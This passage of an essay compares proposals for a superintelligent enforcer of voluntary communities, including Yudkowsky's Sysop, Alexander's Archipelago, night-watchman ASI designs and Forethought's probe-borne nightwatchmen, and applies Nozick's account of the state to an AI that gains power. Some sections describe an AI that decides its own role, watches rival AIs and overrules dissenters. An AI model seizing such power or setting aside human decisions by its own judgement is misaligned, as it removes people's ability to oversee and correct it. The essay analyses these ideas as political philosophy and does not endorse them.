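Strong American courts would protect investors in a freedom city, but they couldn't stop Congress from changing its mind. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had taken over failing competitors in return for favourable accounting rules, which Congress then abolished. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay damages for breaking its agreement, but the new rules remained in force. The banks were in much the same position as Próspera's investors, although they were dealing with a richer and more law-abiding government.

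### Places that have kept their autonomy

Despite these failures, hosts do not always take autonomy back. In 2019 the UN's trade and development agency counted nearly 5,400 special economic zones in 147 economies, and many have lasted for decades. Most offer only lower taxes and simpler customs rules. Their hosts profit from them and keep control of the police and the criminal courts.

A few zones have far more autonomy. The Dubai International Financial Centre has had its own civil and commercial law since 2004, with judges from English-speaking countries, after the United Arab Emirates amended its constitution to permit it. Federal criminal law still applies there. Próspera wanted a similar legal system, but Dubai's rulers chose to create theirs because they hoped to attract banks. A community that rejects its host's values would find it harder to offer the host a comparable benefit.

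Mount Athos, a peninsula in northern Greece, is a better precedent for dissenters. Its monks have largely governed themselves for more than a thousand years, first under Byzantine emperors, then under Ottoman sultans, and now under a Greek constitution that protects their self-government. They still forbid women to enter. They submitted early to the sultans, who didn't share their religion, and paid them taxes. Mount Athos shows that a community can outlast several hosts if it asks for little power over anyone else and each new ruler finds it easier to confirm the arrangement than to end it.

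The Åland Islands, between Finland and Sweden, have the strongest protection. Their Swedish-speaking inhabitants wanted to join Sweden after Finland became independent. In 1921 the League of Nations gave the islands to Finland, on condition that it protect the islanders' language and control of land. Finland's parliament now can't change the law on their autonomy without the consent of the islands' parliament. This rule has worked because Finland generally obeys its own laws and Sweden would notice if it didn't.

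Hong Kong, Romer's model, also had a treaty but lost its autonomy anyway. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised that the city's legal system and freedoms would remain unchanged for 50 years after Britain handed it over in 1997. In 2020 China imposed a national security law, under which the authorities have imprisoned many opposition politicians and activists. Britain called this a breach of the declaration but couldn't make China comply. It could only help people leave, by offering a route to citizenship to Hong Kongers with a form of British nationality, and well over 100,000 people moved.

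A host is most likely to respect a community's autonomy when it gains from the community or would lose a lot by breaking its promise. Legal promises help mainly by increasing that loss. The evidence for this is limited because there have been few ambitious projects, and most had other weaknesses. Those in Madagascar, Honduras and French Polynesia were deals between outsiders and politicians, with little support from people living nearby. The monks and the Ålanders already lived in the places they wanted to govern. The neighbours' consent may matter as much as any legal guarantee.

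### When the host is a superintelligence

An opt-out community would share Próspera's basic weakness if a superintelligence could change the rules of the opt-out by itself. People in the idealized-value order might also resent a community that kept its children from medicines everyone else used, much as Hondurans resented a zone where investors paid lower taxes. If the AI followed what most people wanted, or would want on reflection, that resentment could lead it to act against the dissenters.

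Most of the things that have protected communities from states would be absent under a superintelligence. Honduras faces arbitrators because other states can seize its assets abroad if it refuses to pay. Finland has a neighbor, Sweden, with an interest in Åland's autonomy. A treaty with a superintelligence would have no such backing unless some other power could enforce it. Compensation would do little to deter an AI that ran most of the economy, since it could easily pay any sum.

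A community also couldn't expect to outlast its host. Próspera survived Castro's presidency, and Mount Athos survived the Ottoman empire, but a superintelligence might never lose power. States also overlook small communities or decide that removing them isn't worth the trouble, which is why Britain has left Sealand alone. A superintelligence could watch every community with almost no effort, so a group would survive only if the AI chose to leave it alone. Being useful to the host wouldn't help much either. Malaysia benefits from foreigners who rent rooms in an empty city, but a superintelligence would have little need for their rent.

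In some ways a superintelligence could be a better host. Castro's party had campaigned against the zones, Ravalomanana's opponents used the land deal to bring him down, and the government of French Polynesia faced an election. An AI that needed no votes could keep an unpopular promise for centuries, if its builders had made it reliable enough to keep promises. It also wouldn't need the land or taxes that governments hope to get from a community.

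An AI host that never changed its mind would be dangerous if the original terms were bad. Opponents of the Honduran zones lost in 2013 and won in 2022, and the zones' supporters regained some ground in 2026. Under an unchanging host, the side that lost first would have lost permanently. Åland's rule avoids part of this problem by allowing changes that both the host and the community accept. An opt-out design could include the same rule, so that neither the AI nor a temporary majority of the community could rewrite the terms alone. People born in the community would also need a say, including those who wanted to rejoin the world their parents had left.

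## What would a superintelligent enforcer of voluntary communities do?

Since 2001 several writers have described an enforcer strong enough to protect voluntary communities from one another, usually a superintelligence that upholds a short list of rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Four designs are detailed enough to compare, although one relies on a wizard instead of an AI. They differ in which rules are on the list and who may change it.

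### Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario

Three years before he proposed extrapolating humanity's wishes, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that he expected a benevolent superintelligence to become the operating system of the solar system, and later of all the space that people settle. He called this the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a computer network.

Yudkowsky was responding to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are digital minds living in "polises", computers a few metres across that hold trillions of inhabitants. The polises live in peace, and Yudkowsky thought the novel did not explain why. He gave two arguments against leaving such communities independent.

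One concern is that a community will eventually attack the others. Suppose each new superintelligence runs its own polis, and people move to whichever has the values they like. Most of these AIs may be good, but the first aggressor will destroy everyone who isn't already behind impregnable defences. Yudkowsky compares this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. If each new polis had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one would reach 50 per cent after about 700 polises and 99 per cent after about 4,600. But the argument assumes that the danger doesn't shrink as people learn. If the first polis had that 1 in 1,000 chance and each later one were half as risky as the one before, the chance of ever getting an aggressor would stay below 0.2 per cent.

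His other argument applies if defences are too strong for any attacker. The rulers of a polis could then create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could stop it. Yudkowsky thinks this "hell polis" would be even worse than an aggressor. Kukathas accepted something similar when he allowed that communities in his Federation of Liberty might keep slaves, but those slaves could at least run away, which a mind that exists only on its torturer's computer can't do.

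Neither problem arises under the Sysop. If someone tried to create and abuse another conscious being, the operating system would refuse to run the program. It wouldn't need to search for violations, because people would act on the world only through it. Yudkowsky imagines a person who can do anything with the matter he owns, but gets an "illegal operation" error if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house. He admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but uses it to argue that an all-powerful enforcer needn't be intrusive.

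Communities could have their own virtual operating systems, or "Sysop skins", on top of the Sysop. Yudkowsky doubted that people would live this way, because it didn't seem strange enough to be a real future. He expected the AI to let each of the six billion people then alive choose between staying on Earth and becoming a digital mind with a six-billionth of the solar system. Since digital minds could copy themselves into poverty within seconds, he suggested requiring anyone who created a new citizen to give them a "Minimum Living Space" from their own resources, perhaps enough computing power to think at full speed until the end of the universe.

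People who refused new technology might keep Earth. Yudkowsky thought this would be fair if their share of humanity was at least as large as Earth's share of the solar system's mass. Earth has about three millionths of that mass, so 18,000 people would have been enough. But the Sysop would keep an unobtrusive presence even on Earth, to stop anyone from tormenting an AI on a home computer or absorbing the other refugees.

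Nobody votes on the Sysop's rules, and Yudkowsky says the AI, rather than its programmers, would decide whether there should be a Sysop at all. It would take on the role if it predicted that this would be best for people, and give it up if the prediction changed. It might learn, for example, that no single ruler can be trusted, or that the frustration of people who hate Sysops outweighs the suffering that a Sysop prevents.

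In a March 2001 mailing-list discussion, Jim Fehlinger objected that, over an unlimited time, a Sysop might change in unforeseen ways while everyone still depended on it. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001) that an AI that had chosen the role could also abandon it. If some catastrophe made the arrangement unworkable, people could leave in a lifeboat, "Sysop-free". Torture might then return to the universe, but only because the alternative was extinction.

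Fehlinger had also asked whether a person could leave the Sysop for a universe of their own, whether they could take a friend, and whether everyone could agree to leave together. Yudkowsky quoted these questions without answering them individually. His hell-polis argument suggests that the answer would be no, because people who left could create victims who had never agreed to this, even if everyone alive at the time of leaving had. Nozick lets people contract out of the framework itself, while the Sysop lets them choose any community except one without a Sysop.

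### Alexander's Archipelago

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) begins with a problem in the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If only violence and theft count as harm, the government can't act against practices such as tobacco advertising, even though it makes people more likely to smoke. If indirect harms count too, every group can claim that another group's way of life damages society and ask the government to ban it. Alexander expects arguments about indirect harm to go on forever, so he imagines a world where people who disagree can live apart.

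A wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to support itself. Some groups found strict Christian communities, others ban offensive films, and people who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts at work. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, which has these duties:

- It keeps a military, paid for by the communities, to defeat any community that invades another.
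- It stops communities from harming one another indirectly, for instance by causing global warming.
- It prevents anyone from broadcasting into a community that doesn't want to listen.
- It gives a free ticket out to anyone who asks at one of its embassies.
- It teaches every child a class about the other communities and how to leave for them.
- It may charge extra tax to people who raise their children in a community with expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

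Alexander treats protecting children as UniGov's most important task. He realises that an abused child may not know that escape is possible, or may believe that leaving would betray the family. He goes further than Hope and Ludlow because the class he proposes would require UniGov to decide what a balanced picture of the outside world would be, which they thought no neutral authority could do.

UniGov learns about violations mainly from people who come forward, and from a teacher and an embassy within reach. This is much less intrusive than a Sysop. But a community may refuse all outside information except the class, so an adult who missed the class might never hear that she can leave. If a community threatens people who try to leave, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Alexander is joking about the method, but a penalty on a whole community would also hurt the people held there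 by force.

Communities decide nearly everything else, and may even have an absolute monarch. They can also refuse newcomers, but the capital, which UniGov runs, admits everyone. The passengers of the *St. Louis* would have had somewhere to land. The essay doesn't explain how anyone would change UniGov's rules. Alexander imagines that people are patriotic about the Archipelago and mostly happy to pay its taxes.

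Critics of the essay ask who would command the military and write the curriculum, and object that the islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. They also predict that communities would fall apart, because anyone who lost an argument could leave with a few friends. They add that people who wanted modern goods would have to live in large communities, whatever the rules there. Others think the essay has no lesson for a world without wizards. Defenders answer that the Archipelago is a standard for judging whether a real change, such as a state's secession, brings people closer to free association.

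Alexander shares some of these doubts. The real world has no frontier of empty land, and he notes that few Americans move to another state for political reasons, even though they can do so by renting a room there. He asks, "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" He recommends smaller steps, such as letting a conservative Christian law school in Canada keep its rules.

A superintelligence could supply much of what Alexander's wizard supplies, including ships, goods and perhaps new land in space. This would address the objection that small communities couldn't support themselves, but leave open who controls UniGov. The wizard has no wish to rule, and nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI wouldn't want to.

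### A night watchman for the great powers

The 2025 essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies Nozick's name for a minimal state to an artificial superintelligence (ASI). An AI alignment researcher wrote it after a week at Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. The essay mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple considered nearly the same idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022.

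The author imagines that the United States and China are racing to build a superintelligence, and that researchers have learned how to align one. Either country might start a war to stop the other from winning, so they agree to build one AI together, whose job is to keep the peace. They write down its duties in advance and inspect its training to make sure nobody has given it secret loyalties.

This watchman would prevent invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia that the attack would fail, and if necessary destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. But it would leave individual murders to national governments. In this respect it would do less than Nozick's state, which also protects individuals.

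In other respects it does more:

- **Rival AIs.** The watchman would block the training of any superintelligence that might overpower it, or inspect the system to make sure that it was safe. Nozick's state also prevents rivals from displacing it, but it doesn't supervise a whole field of technology. The watchman would keep improving itself so that it could permit more powerful AIs over time.
- **Early claims to space.** The author asks us to imagine that in 1700 England gave up Canada in return for the whole galaxy outside Earth. The treaty should not bind anyone now, because its signatories couldn't speak for later generations and didn't know what they were giving away. If Singapore bought a large part of the universe today and sent probes to settle it, the watchman would stop them. Nozick's state might also limit such a claim if it left other people worse off, but it has no general duty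 to hold bargains back until people understand them better.
- **Lock-in.** The watchman would stop governments from using AI to make their own rule permanent. Nozick lets people found a community with an absolute ruler if they want one.
- **Underhanded negotiation.** The watchman would stop the United States from threatening to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a treaty. Nozick thought a state could restrict blackmail, but the watchman would have to judge every kind of pressure that countries put on one another.

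These extra duties keep decisions open until people are wiser. That is a reasonable aim, but it isn't neutral between someone who wants to settle the stars now and someone who wants to wait.

The watchman would detect violations through what the author calls minimally intrusive surveillance. It could see armies easily but would have more trouble finding a terrorist growing a virus, a problem the author guesses is manageable. It would also have to monitor the training of advanced AIs closely.

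It would leave almost everything else to existing states, which could even form a world government if they did so without coercion. None of its duties protects a person's right to leave a state. It would have stopped an invasion of East Germany, but probably not the building of the Berlin Wall, unless it treated the regime as a case of lock-in. The author accepts that China might join only if the agreement made an exception for Taiwan.

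A panel of people or AIs could settle unclear cases, or the watchman could estimate what agreement a panel would reach. Changing its duties, or retiring it, would take a consensus of the major powers. The author would avoid naming those powers in the rules, because the United States and China may not matter in a hundred years. In a comment on the essay, a reader points out that war is now the last resort when negotiations fail, so a watchman that banned war would need to specify what happens instead. Countries could keep what they have on Earth, but nobody owns anything in space yet, so any default there would favour someone. People without a state of their own wouldn't take part in that negotiation.

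### A nightwatchman on every probe

In July 2026 the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of a much faster and more dangerous transition. *AI 2040* instead recommends that the United States and China agree to slow down, inspect each other's computing centres, and use the extra time to make AI safe.

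Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people would eventually hand AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". An American president would still make everyday decisions, but the AI in charge of the nuclear missiles would refuse to launch them during a coup. The plan's rules about space were moved to an epilogue and a supplement, partly out of concern that officials would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

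Under these rules, people hold claims to parts of space and can sell them for property on Earth. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* reports that the supplement also considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, and a gradual release in which people divide a tenth of space now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium. The critique objects that the people who are rich when superintelligence arrives could buy up the universe, and someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. It compares the scheme to Russia's privatisation after communism, when ordinary people sold their vouchers cheaply and a few buyers gained control. It proposes giving everyone a share they can't sell.

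A share of space also gives its owner somewhere to go. A person who sold theirs would keep formal exit but might lose effective exit, so a ban on selling would work like Hope and Ludlow's rule that members must keep enough resources to leave. One reader of the plan doubts that many people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy most of the claims. But how many would sell depends on how much buyers are willing to offer poor people.

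The supplement suggests enforcing property rights by putting a nightwatchman ASI on every probe sent to another star, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this into a fuller design. It starts from the premise that distance makes central government useless. If one civilisation conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and might prefer not to get involved. The enforcer therefore has to be there already to prevent the crime.

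#### The code

Each nightwatchman would remain stronger than anything else in its colony, and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself aboard. It would enforce a universal code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The reasons resemble Yudkowsky's. Even if any given star system is very unlikely to go badly wrong, some will if there are enough of them, and a well-defended colony could torture its inhabitants without fear of a rescue.

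Forethought adds two dangers that he didn't discuss in the Sysop Scenario. Colonists might waste the energy of whole stars in a race to claim territory, so the nightwatchman would enforce limits on racing. It might also be physically possible to trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a technologically mature civilisation could do this deliberately.

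The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between people in different star systems, as Nozick's state would within a country. Perhaps it would also collect taxes for public goods, which Nozick's state could not.

#### Surveillance and change

To detect violations, a nightwatchman would monitor the building of new superintelligences and the use of computers, and perhaps every large factory in its star system. Surveillance could be looser for minor offences such as avoiding taxes. For the worst dangers, Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all civilisations and all of the future to be far below one. If people settled a million star systems in each of a billion galaxies, the chance of failure in each system would have to be far below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, a figure nobody could confirm by testing.

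Colonies could govern themselves however they liked within the code. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal if engineers couldn't guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce nothing beyond the code.

Legitimate authorities could change the code, for instance after a universal vote, and send the update to every nightwatchman. But the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant colonies out of reach, after which no update could correct a mistake in the code there. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once colonies could no longer affect one another. This would end the surveillance, but nothing would then stop a colony from torturing its own people.

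Forethought calls the launch of the nightwatchmen a lock-in event and credits Avi Parrack with an earlier version of the proposal. Parrack had long opposed it because he feared lock-in and tyranny. He changed his mind partly because he concluded that strong defences aren't enough to prevent catastrophe. He hopes people can set definitions of "catastrophe" and "tyranny" that later generations can amend.

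The acts an enforcer should forbid are hard to define. *AI 2040* forbids slavery and torture, but its supplement says a superintelligence might need to reflect for some time to work out exactly what the ban covers. In a discussion of the plan, a reader asked why AIs that could settle this question wouldn't also settle most other questions in philosophy. A co-author replied that they might, and that using them this way is basically right. A religious colony that considered harsh discipline a duty would then live under an AI's judgement of what counts as torture, even if its founders had left Earth to escape such judgements.

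### How the designs compare

| | Sysop Scenario (2001) | UniGov (2014) | Night-watchman ASI (2025) | Nightwatchman on every probe (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it enforces** | Bans on aggression and on abusing conscious beings; property shares | Peace, limits on pollution and unwanted media, free exit, a class for children | Peace between states; limits on rival AIs, space claims, lock-in and extortion | Property rights; bans on destroying the universe and on astronomical suffering |
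| **How it detects violations** | Every action passes through it | Embassies, teachers and people who come forward | Limited surveillance; inspection of AI training | Monitoring of industry, computers and new AIs |
| **What it leaves to communities** | Everything else, through "skins" | Almost everything else | National government, including ordinary crime | Self-government within the code |
| **How rules change** | The AI changes its mind | Alexander doesn't specify | Consensus of the major powers | Updates from legitimate authorities |
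| **Does it protect a person's right to leave?** | Yes, by preventing coercion, but nobody may leave the Sysop | Yes, explicitly | No | Not explicitly |

The later designs give the enforcer fewer duties towards individuals. Yudkowsky's Sysop protects each conscious being, and UniGov looks for children who may want to leave, but the watchman of 2025 mainly protects states. Forethought's nightwatchmen would act against suffering only if it were enormous in scale. Narrower duties make it easier for governments to agree and give communities more freedom, but a member like Meliha, who doesn't know that life could be different, gets no help.

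### Which designs let people leave an idealized-value order?

None of the writers set out to design an exit from an order based on idealized values. Yudkowsky's design comes closest to describing such an order, because a benevolent AI decides what is best for people, though in 2001 he had not yet proposed extrapolating their wishes. People who disliked the new digital society could stay on Earth and live by their own values, but they would still be under the Sysop, the AI whose judgement produced that society.

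The other designs assume that no order based on idealized values exists. Alexander's is the easiest to convert into an opt-out from one. If a superintelligence ran the capital on idealized values, people could live there by default and leave for an island if they objected. But the same authority would then run the society that people were leaving and teach their children about the alternatives. It would be safer for someone else to run the class and the embassies.

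The 2025 essay proposes delaying the choice of any final order. If nations later founded an order based on idealized values without coercion, the night watchman would have no reason to object. It would protect people who refused to join only if they had their own state. The major powers, which might be the same ones that had just founded the new order, could also agree to retire the watchman.

Forethought rejects an immensely wise AI that makes all the important decisions in every star system. A single colony could still choose to be run by such an AI, and the universal code wouldn't give that colony's dissenters a right to leave. One reader of *AI 2040* suggested adding exit rights to its rules, and another asked why nobody was discussing extrapolated values. The first replied that he knew of no short explanation of extrapolated values that an ordinary intelligent reader would find fair.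 A framework of voluntary communities is easier to explain, which may give it a political advantage even among people who would prefer extrapolated values.

For Forethought's design to be an opt-out, its code would need to include a right to leave, and dissenters would need guaranteed access to a ship and to a colony willing to take them. Under the present rules, the ship would also have to carry a nightwatchman.

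## Could one enforcer come to power without wronging anyone?

The designs for a superintelligent enforcer all begin with the enforcer already in charge, but people who never wanted one will ask how it got there. If it took power by force, it wronged everyone it subdued. Nozick faced the same question about the state. The philosopher Eric Mack recounts that Nozick had a long conversation in the late 1960s with the economist Murray Rothbard, an anarchist who thought that private firms should sell protection and that even a minimal state violates people's rights. Nozick's answer, which fills the first part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is a story in which a minimal state emerges without anyone setting out to create one or violating anyone's rights.

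### From no state to a minimal state

The story begins in what John Locke called the state of nature, where people have rights but no government. Everyone may defend themselves, recover what a thief has taken, and punish wrongdoers in proportion to the wrong. But because people judge their own cases, they overestimate the harm they have suffered and punish too harshly. The other side retaliates, and neither can be sure when the feud is over. Weak people also can't punish strong ones.

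Neighbours therefore form protective associations, whose members answer one another's calls for help. But everyone is always on call, and a quarrelsome member can drag the rest into his fights. So some people start agencies that sell protection, offering different policies at different prices and a procedure for determining who is in the right. An agency has no rights of its own and may do only what its clients could do for themselves and have authorised it to do.

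Nozick thinks that one agency will come to dominate each territory. Unlike a dentist, who can be useful without being the best in town, a protection agency fails its clients whenever they quarrel with clients of a stronger one. If two agencies reach opposite verdicts and fight, one may keep winning, and the loser's clients will switch to the winner. Alternatively, each may win near its own headquarters, and clients will move or switch until each agency has its own territory. If the agencies are evenly matched, they will tire of fighting and agree on a common court of appeal, which Nozick thinks makes them parts of a single system. The firm or federation that prevails is the dominant protective agency.

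A few people may still belong to no agency. Nozick calls them independents and gives the hypothetical example of native Americans who were never driven off their land and refused to join the settlers' society. People who opt out of an idealized-value order would be in much the same position.

Suppose an independent reads tea leaves, concludes that a client of the agency stole his horse, and comes to punish the client. Nozick argues that anyone may resist a procedure that is unreliable or unfair, or that nobody has shown to be reliable and fair. The client can pass this right to his agency, which may then punish anyone who uses such a procedure on a client, even a guilty one. Once the agency enforces this rule, it is what Nozick calls an ultraminimal state, which controls the use of force but protects only its clients.

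The agency claims no special right, and Nozick grants that the independent may also resist procedures that really are unreliable, including the agency's. But the agency believes its own procedures are reliable, and nobody else is strong enough to enforce a different opinion, so it alone can act "by its own lights". Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly because it comes from the agency's strength, not from an exclusive right. He denies that might makes right, but he accepts that the strong decide which prohibitions other people have to obey.

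### What the agency owes the people it forbids

Independents who may no longer punish the agency's clients can't credibly threaten them either, so they become easy victims. Nozick says the agency owes the independents compensation for this. Under his principle of compensation, people who forbid an activity because it might harm them must make up for any disadvantage the ban causes, if the activity might have turned out to be harmless.

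Nozick's example is an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. Nearly everyone drives, and life is hard without a car, so the others must compensate him. But they needn't pay his whole taxi bill, since driving would have cost him money too. If taxis cost him 300 a month and a car would have cost 200, they owe him 100. They would owe nothing to a man they stopped from playing Russian roulette on them. They would also owe nothing to a manufacturer they forbade to use an unusually dangerous process, as long as he had other ways to earn a living, because he would be worse off than before but no worse off than people normally are.

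The cheapest way to compensate independents is usually to protect them against the agency's clients. Suppose a basic policy costs 100 a year.

- Ida used to spend 30 a year on enforcing her rights, and could comfortably spare another 20. The agency owes her 50 towards a policy, and she pays the rest.
- Omar used his own time instead of money and has nothing to spare. The agency owes him the full 100.
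- Rosa can easily afford a policy, so the agency owes her nothing.

If there are 40 people like Ida and 20 like Omar, the agency owes 4,000 in total, which adds 2 to the bill of each of its 2,000 paying clients. Nozick says the clients are paying for their own safety, even though this looks like a welfare programme, because the extra 2 is the price of stopping the independents from using their own methods on clients. He doesn't expect many clients to cancel their policies to get the subsidy, since it covers only what people can't afford and protects them only against the agency's paying clients.

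An agency that pays this compensation protects almost everyone in its territory and so has become a minimal state, but nothing forces it to pay. Nozick admits that he assumes people will generally do what morality requires, which is a lot to assume about an agency that nobody can resist.

### Objections from the anarchists

Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* is the book-chapter version of Rothbard's 1977 reply to Nozick in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*. Rothbard denies that any agency would come to dominate. Fighting is expensive, so agencies would agree on arbitrators in advance, and hundreds of arbitrators would not form a single court system. At the medieval fairs of Champagne, courts run by merchants, nobles and the Church competed for business, and none of them took over.

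In *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, Roy Childs (1977) also denies that the agencies would form a monopoly. According to Rothbard, Childs says we might as well call all the farmers in a country a monopoly because they all produce food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Nozick faces a dilemma, because if the agencies really compete, there is no state, and if they don't, nothing in the market keeps protection good or cheap.

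Cofone's *La mano invisible aplaude de nuevo* (2013) answers Childs by treating security as a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they pay for it. This may explain why markets would supply too little protection, but it doesn't entitle one supplier to forbid the others. Nozick's own point that the worth of protection depends on the strength of the other side is a better reply. It might be more plausible for superintelligences than for security firms if a small lead in ability decided every conflict, though it is far from certain that such a lead would.

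Childs also objects that an agency that outlaws its competitors makes a deliberate decision, which is hardly an invisible-hand process. Nozick can reply that the agency means only to protect its clients and then give the compensation it owes, and that the state is a by-product. That is a fair account of how the state arises, but it doesn't show that the decision was permissible.

That same year, the legal scholar Randy Barnett argued against the right to a reliable procedure. If the client did steal the horse, the man with the tea leaves has punished a thief, and it is hard to see whose rights he violated. Nozick anticipated this objection, saying that someone who takes an object from a thief without knowing it was stolen acts wrongly, even though the thief had no right to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that people can act wrongly without violating anyone's rights, and that only a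 violation of rights would justify the agency's use of force.

Rothbard's greatest worry is that there is no natural stopping point once risk alone justifies force. A government could then ban alcohol because people commit more crimes when they are drunk, and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. Nozick's discussion of war suggests a limit. Suppose a country has started the countdown on a device that has a 5 per cent chance of conquering its neighbour. The neighbour may attack first. But it may not attack a country that is merely building up its army, even if the chance of an eventual invasion is also 5 per cent, because that country would still have to decide to invade. By the same reasoning, a government may not stop a man from buying whisky, because he would still have to decide to hurt someone.

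Rothbard also asks why the independents may not forbid the dominant agency's risky activities. Nozick answers that they may, if its procedures really are unreliable, but that they are too weak to do so. I think his story is weakest here, because it involves no wrongdoing only if the agency is right about its own reliability. If the agency is wrong, it punishes independents for justified self-defence, and nobody can overrule it.

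Nozick's argument also depends on a weak idea of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that he lets the agency override an independent's rights as long as it compensates them, although elsewhere he says that a system like this uses people as means. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that his attempt fails at every step, largely because he treats natural rights as restricted instead of absolute. This matters for a superintelligence, which could compensate almost anyone for almost anything. If rights protected people only against ending up worse off, it could overrule a dissenter's choices every day and owe her nothing, as long as it kept her healthy and rich.

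### What a merely possible history can justify

No known state began in the way Nozick describes. Rothbard says that every state whose origins we know began in conquest and exploitation, and concludes that Nozick should call for abolishing them all and wait for his invisible-hand process to produce a better one.

But Nozick never meant the story as history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* describes it as an attempt to explain politics in non-political terms, which can be illuminating even if events went differently. Lind's *The Failure of Nozick's Invisible-Hand Justification of the Political State* distinguishes explaining the state from justifying it. As a justification, a possible history can refute the claim that every state must violate rights, but it can't show that any particular state arose without violating them. Similarly, showing that a collector could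 have bought a painting honestly proves that owning it isn't wrong in itself, but he may still have stolen it.

How an enforcer behaves now may matter more than how it came to power. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical gang that seizes power by murder and plunder, then repents and uses its power only to protect people's rights. Bader suggests Nozick's story could also be a guide to correcting past injustice. On this view, existing states should shrink to the kind that would have arisen without injustice, just as a thief's heirs should restore what people would have owned without the theft.

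Possible histories are easy to invent, though. Nozick describes one in which free people make a series of permissible deals that leave them under a democracy with unlimited power over them, and he doesn't think this justifies such a democracy. Someone could also imagine everyone on Earth freely signing away every decision to a superintelligence, but this imagined history wouldn't justify an AI that had taken those decisions without asking.

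### A superintelligence as a protective agency

A superintelligence could follow Nozick's path only if people chose it as their protector, which the customers of an AI company have not done. In Nozick's account, an agency has only the rights that its clients hand over, and someone who pays for help with her tax return has not authorised the company's AI to punish people on her behalf.

Even people who subscribe might do so for the wrong reason. Nozick distinguishes a protective service from a protection racket, which sells people protection from a danger it creates. A company that built a dangerous superintelligence and then charged people to be safe from it would be running a racket.

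The company might instead offer to protect its clients from other people's AIs. Nozick would let it stop a rival from using a reckless AI to judge and punish those clients. Whether it could stop the rival from building the AI depends on his distinction between the device and the army. If the builders can't control their AI, switching it on resembles starting the countdown, and others may prevent it. If the AI reliably obeys its builders, it resembles an army, whose owners would still have to decide to misuse it. An AI that made its own decisions would fall in between, because Nozick was thinking of decisions by the people involved.

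Nozick's protection agency may not forbid a competitor merely for becoming strong, and he expects others to try to win its customers and replace it. By that standard, the watchman in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* should inspect rival AIs but not block their training.

Under the principle of compensation, the enforcer would owe most builders little. Unlike driving, building a superintelligence isn't something almost everyone does, and a company that can still earn money from ordinary software is like the manufacturer with other profitable processes. A small country that was building a superintelligence to defend itself has a stronger claim. If the ban left it unable to defend itself against anyone, the enforcer would have to protect it against everyone. Nozick's agency protects independents only against its own clients, because its clients are the only people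 it stops independents from punishing.

If dominance came from a race, people would have had even less choice. Nozick describes a similar case as a game in which two people each decide whether to join a protective agency and try to keep the other out of one. If only one joins, he gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both join, they get 5 each. If neither joins, they might get 7 each. Joining is better for each whatever the other does, since 10 is more than 7 and 5 is more than 0. So both join and get 5, although both would have preferred 7. Nozick remarks that the state, often presented as the solution to this kind of trap, "would instead be its unfortunate outcome" here.

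Two countries racing to build a superintelligence could be in the same trap. Each might race because it trusts its own intentions more than its rival's, as Nozick expects people to do. But Nozick's players risk only their own positions, while the two countries would also endanger billions of other people. Even if the winner treated those people well afterwards, it would have wronged them by endangering them without their consent.

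### If the best judge may forbid the others

What Nozick says about unreliable procedures has a further consequence for a superintelligence, though this is an inference he doesn't draw himself. He holds that nobody may punish a person without having established their guilt "through being in the best feasible position for ascertaining this".

If human courts convict 2 of every 100 innocent people they try, and a superintelligent judge convicts 1 in 100,000, an innocent defendant is 2,000 times as likely to be wrongfully convicted in a human court. A court that refused to consult the machine would not be in the best feasible position to know who was guilty, so it would not be entitled to punish anyone. The enforcer could forbid every human court to try its clients, for the same reason that Nozick's agency could stop the man who judges guilt by reading tea leaves. If nearly everyone were a client,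 human courts would have almost no one left to try.

His principles also limit this conclusion. People may agree to a less reliable procedure, and the agency may not interfere when independents settle disputes among themselves in ways they accept. A religious colony could therefore keep its elders' court for members who accepted it. But a member whom the elders accused of theft could become a client of the enforcer the night before his trial, without leaving the colony, and the elders would lose their power to punish him. Some members would welcome that protection, but the elders would have authority only over people who chose to obey them.

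Another limit is that the accused has a right to see evidence that a procedure is reliable and fair. A superintelligence might have an excellent record and still reason in ways that no defendant could follow. If a good record isn't enough evidence, people could justifiably resist its verdicts, though they would be no more likely to succeed than Nozick's independents.

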